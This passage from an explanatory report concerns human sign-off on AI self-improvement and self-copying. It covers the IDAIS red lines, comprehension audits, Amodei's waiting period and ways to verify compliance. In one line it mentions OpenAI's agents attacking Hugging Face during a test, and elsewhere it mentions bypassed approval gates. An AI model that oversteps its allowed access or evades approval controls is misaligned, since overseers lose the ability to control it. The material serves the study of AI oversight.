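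OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo addresses part of this. Apollo may talk to employees but cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from having rumors published as findings, but it could also keep an employee's account of a bypassed gate out of the report if the logs that would confirm it no longer exist. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the program's conditions unacceptable.

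## Should AI systems need human approval to improve or copy themselves?

An approval gate can hold an email or a payment because each takes place in a single tool call. Self-improvement is much harder to gate, yet some of the field's best-known scientists have called for human approval there too. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of "red lines". The first would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the signatories, along with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks earned them a Turing Award.

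IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would require human approval before an AI system improves itself, makes an exact copy of itself, or builds a new AI system of similar or greater ability. The scientists also wanted developers to be required to show convincingly that their systems will not cross this line. An earlier joint statement, described in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, relied on a kill switch instead. Operators would have to immediately terminate any AI system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies.

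A human approval rule is easier to enforce for copying than for self-improvement. A model's weights are files, so a gate can control the credential for their storage and block any transfer to a machine outside an approved list. The rule would need an exception for routine copies, because companies constantly start new copies of a model to serve more customers.

### What counts as self-improvement?

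Improving an AI system takes thousands of code changes and experiments rather than a single step like a file transfer, and AI systems already do much of this work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the attribution has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

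The figure does not mean that Claude did 80% of the work of improving Claude, because much of a company's code has nothing to do with training, and people at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on. But Claude also does work that is directly related to training. Anthropic regularly tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

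Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. If the red line on self-improvement covered every contribution of this kind, AI companies would have crossed it long ago. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding.

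A company could ask for a signature at several points along the way.

| When a person signs | What the signature would miss |
|---|---|
| Before each code change is merged | The combined effect of many small changes, and experiments that never reach the main codebase |
| Before each large training run | Improvements that need no large run, such as a better harness, and faults in code that nobody read |
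| Before the first internal use of a new model | Harm during training or testing |
| Before a new model works on its successor | Work by older models, and capability research under another label |
| Before public release | Everything the model does inside the company |

Having a human sign off on each change would take a lot of time. Suppose a company merged 2,000 changes a week in 2024 and spent ten minutes reviewing each. It would have needed about eight full-time reviewers. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and an eightfold rise in the number of changes would require about 67 reviewers. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck, and approving changes faster would lead to approval fatigue.

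Even careful reviewers could miss how much small changes add up. If 1,000 changes each make training 0.1% more efficient, together they make it about 2.7 times as efficient (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7), although no single change looks worth stopping.

A large training run is a better point at which to require approval, because it needs thousands of chips and the software that assigns chips to jobs can hold a request until somebody approves it. As with payments, the rule should limit the total across runs as well as each run. Requiring a second approval before internal use would let the approver see test results that did not exist when training began. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents started during a test, so this second approval would have come too late to prevent it.

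Any such trigger will be somewhat arbitrary. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define a good red line for automated research. One warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. That is a fair criticism of a limit on chips, since a clever idea might improve a model more than a larger run would. But software can't enforce a rule against "dangerous self-improvement" unless someone defines it in measurable terms.

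### Does the person signing understand the work?

At any step that requires approval, the person signing may not understand what the AI systems have done. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and that companies can follow the IDAIS rule only if their staff understand the work they approve. They propose testing that understanding with comprehension audits, which resemble an oral thesis defense.

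1. The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that is producing much more code with fewer review comments.
2. They study the code, results and records of decisions, and prepare questions. The team does not yet know about the audit.
3. They call in the people responsible at short notice. If the meeting does not happen in time, the work goes on hold.
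4. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on, how it can fail and what changed along the way.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. The team can appeal to a review board.

The auditors should preferably be outsiders with a specialist's technical knowledge and the kind of long-term access to the company that embedded evaluators have. They may not audit work they contributed to. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person on the team must be able to answer for it. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. It does not have to explain the resulting model's behavior beyond what the field currently knows.

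That last exemption is unavoidable, but it limits what a pass can prove. A team could understand every step of a training run and still not know whether the resulting model will try to deceive them.

#### A fail and a pass

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built software, mostly written by agents, that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditor that the ranking excludes any run that ends early. But a colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the others. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although a reviewer had looked at every change.

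In the second case, an engineer cannot explain why a test score changed by six points between two runs, but lists three possible causes, knows which to check first, and can point to a log entry recording the decision to postpone the investigation. The engineer's argument for trusting the second run is flawed. The team still passes because it understands its own work, including what it left unresolved, though the auditors recommend more rigor.

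#### Cheating and blame

A team that expected the audit could cram for it or have an AI system supply the answers. Short notice makes cramming harder, and follow-up questions help expose rehearsed answers, as the question about unfinished runs did. Contributors must say if they learned something only after finishing the work, and the auditors compare their answers with records made during the work. In the meeting, contributors can use an AI assistant to find and display code but not to analyze it or write answers. The auditors can fail a team they suspect of cheating.

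The audit also depends on a blameless culture, in which a poor result cannot lead to discipline or a worse performance review. People who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff, and anxiety can make someone who understands the work look ignorant. Blaming individuals could also make them scapegoats when their company gave them more AI-written code than anyone could follow.

The consequences apply to the work rather than to individuals. After a fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the failed work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its right to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. This would put some pressure back on individuals, since colleagues are likely to remember who delayed a launch.

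#### What evidence is there?

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues' main evidence is about the problem such an audit is meant to solve. They studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI, and compared early 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. The amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but comments per line on those changes fell to 46% of the early 2024 level. For changes with traces of AI use, the rate fell to 36%.

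This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but it does not measure their understanding. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would comment on. The decline was also nearly as steep for changes without detectable AI use, although some of those probably contained undetected AI-written code. Public projects may also differ from a frontier developer's private work.

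The researchers also calculated how many audits a company would need. If a quarter of its work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same probability requires 90. The method can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with a modest number of audits, but would probably miss one badly understood change.

The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. If it found no gaps in the staff's understanding, that could mean that they understand their work well or that the audit is too easy. Including work that the company already knows its staff do not understand, such as a planted request at a payment gate, would help distinguish between these explanations.

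### Speed limits, a halt or full automation

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development but wants the law to prevent full self-improvement. On November 30, 2026, he proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that safety and security research is exempt. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors.

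A waiting period is weaker than a sign-off stop because the model can start work on its successor when the 14 days end, even if nobody has approved this. The wait only gives people time to find a reason to object. Another part of Amodei's outline is closer to the IDAIS rule because it would let the government or licensed testers block a company's internal training.

Others want much stricter limits. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the Future of Life Institute's response to a call by heads of state for control of frontier AI, Brakel (2026) urges countries to press companies to limit self-improvement now and keep the limits until research has made it safe. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the institute also signed, objects that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and asks for a common threshold that outsiders verify. In *Reacting to Dario's "We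 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

Some researchers are working toward full automation. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Lu and colleagues describe how to automate AI research from end to end without human inspection, and a startup called Recursive that embraces self-improvement. Both groups acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that the IDAIS rule should stand until somebody makes a strong, evidence-based case that a system is safe without human oversight.

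### Lost speed

Slower AI research could delay new medicines and other benefits, but the think tank IFP argues that limiting automated research would not necessarily slow innovation overall, because companies could move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing models. Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast".

A waiting period slows a company's research only to the extent that the new model is better at research than the older one, which can keep working during the wait. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster. In 14 days, the older model does what the new one would have done in 11.7, so the wait sets the company back 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would set it back 15 days. Testers get the full 14 or 90 days to examine the new model before it influences the next one.

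The same calculation shows that a waiting period slows progress very little. Häggström, who considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate, estimates that it would delay progress by at most 84 days over six generations of models, on the generous assumption that all progress stops during each wait. If each new model were 20% better at research than its predecessor, the delay would be about 14 days. It would be longer if the improvement were much larger, which is also when a delay would matter most.

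The evidence is mixed on how much AI speeds up AI progress. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress as of August 2026. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

### Rivals who do not stop

A company that waits for human approval may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic argues that a company pausing alone would mainly change who leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

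Häggström rejects this condition, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do. Lifland argues on more strategic grounds that an early American pause would show China that the United States was serious about a deal, and that if negotiations failed, American companies could resume at the slowest pace that would keep them from losing to China. That plan depends on noticing in time that the negotiations have failed.

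The AI researcher Jeremy Howard would rather open up self-improvement than slow it down, but he has suggested a test for companies that claim to want a slowdown. In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. This would reduce the leader's advantage, but it would not stop progress at the frontier for long, because a rival could use the model to overtake the leader.

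A company can adopt a sign-off rule on its own more easily than a pause, because it can approve a training run in a day if the evidence is good. But a company in a close race with competitors might approve every run.

### Can anyone check?

Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that a company or country has an enormous incentive to cheat, because it could take the lead while the others waited. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that Anthropic's call for a slowdown is genuine, and the company did not answer questions about how a slowdown would work.

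Brakel and IFP both want governments to invest in technology that can verify what AI chips are doing. IFP also recommends building a data center whose use outsiders could fully verify. Bodkin and colleagues say that a secret project could escape an audit of a company's staff but would still need large amounts of computing power, which the company normally tracks.

Some approval requirements are easier to audit than others. A large training run uses chips and electricity, so a data center's owner or an electricity supplier may have records that the AI company cannot edit. An auditor could compare those records with the signed approvals. Violating a ban on using a new model for capability research would leave no such record outside the company. The same model on the same chips could be testing a safety measure or designing its successor, and an auditor would need the company's internal logs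 to find out which.
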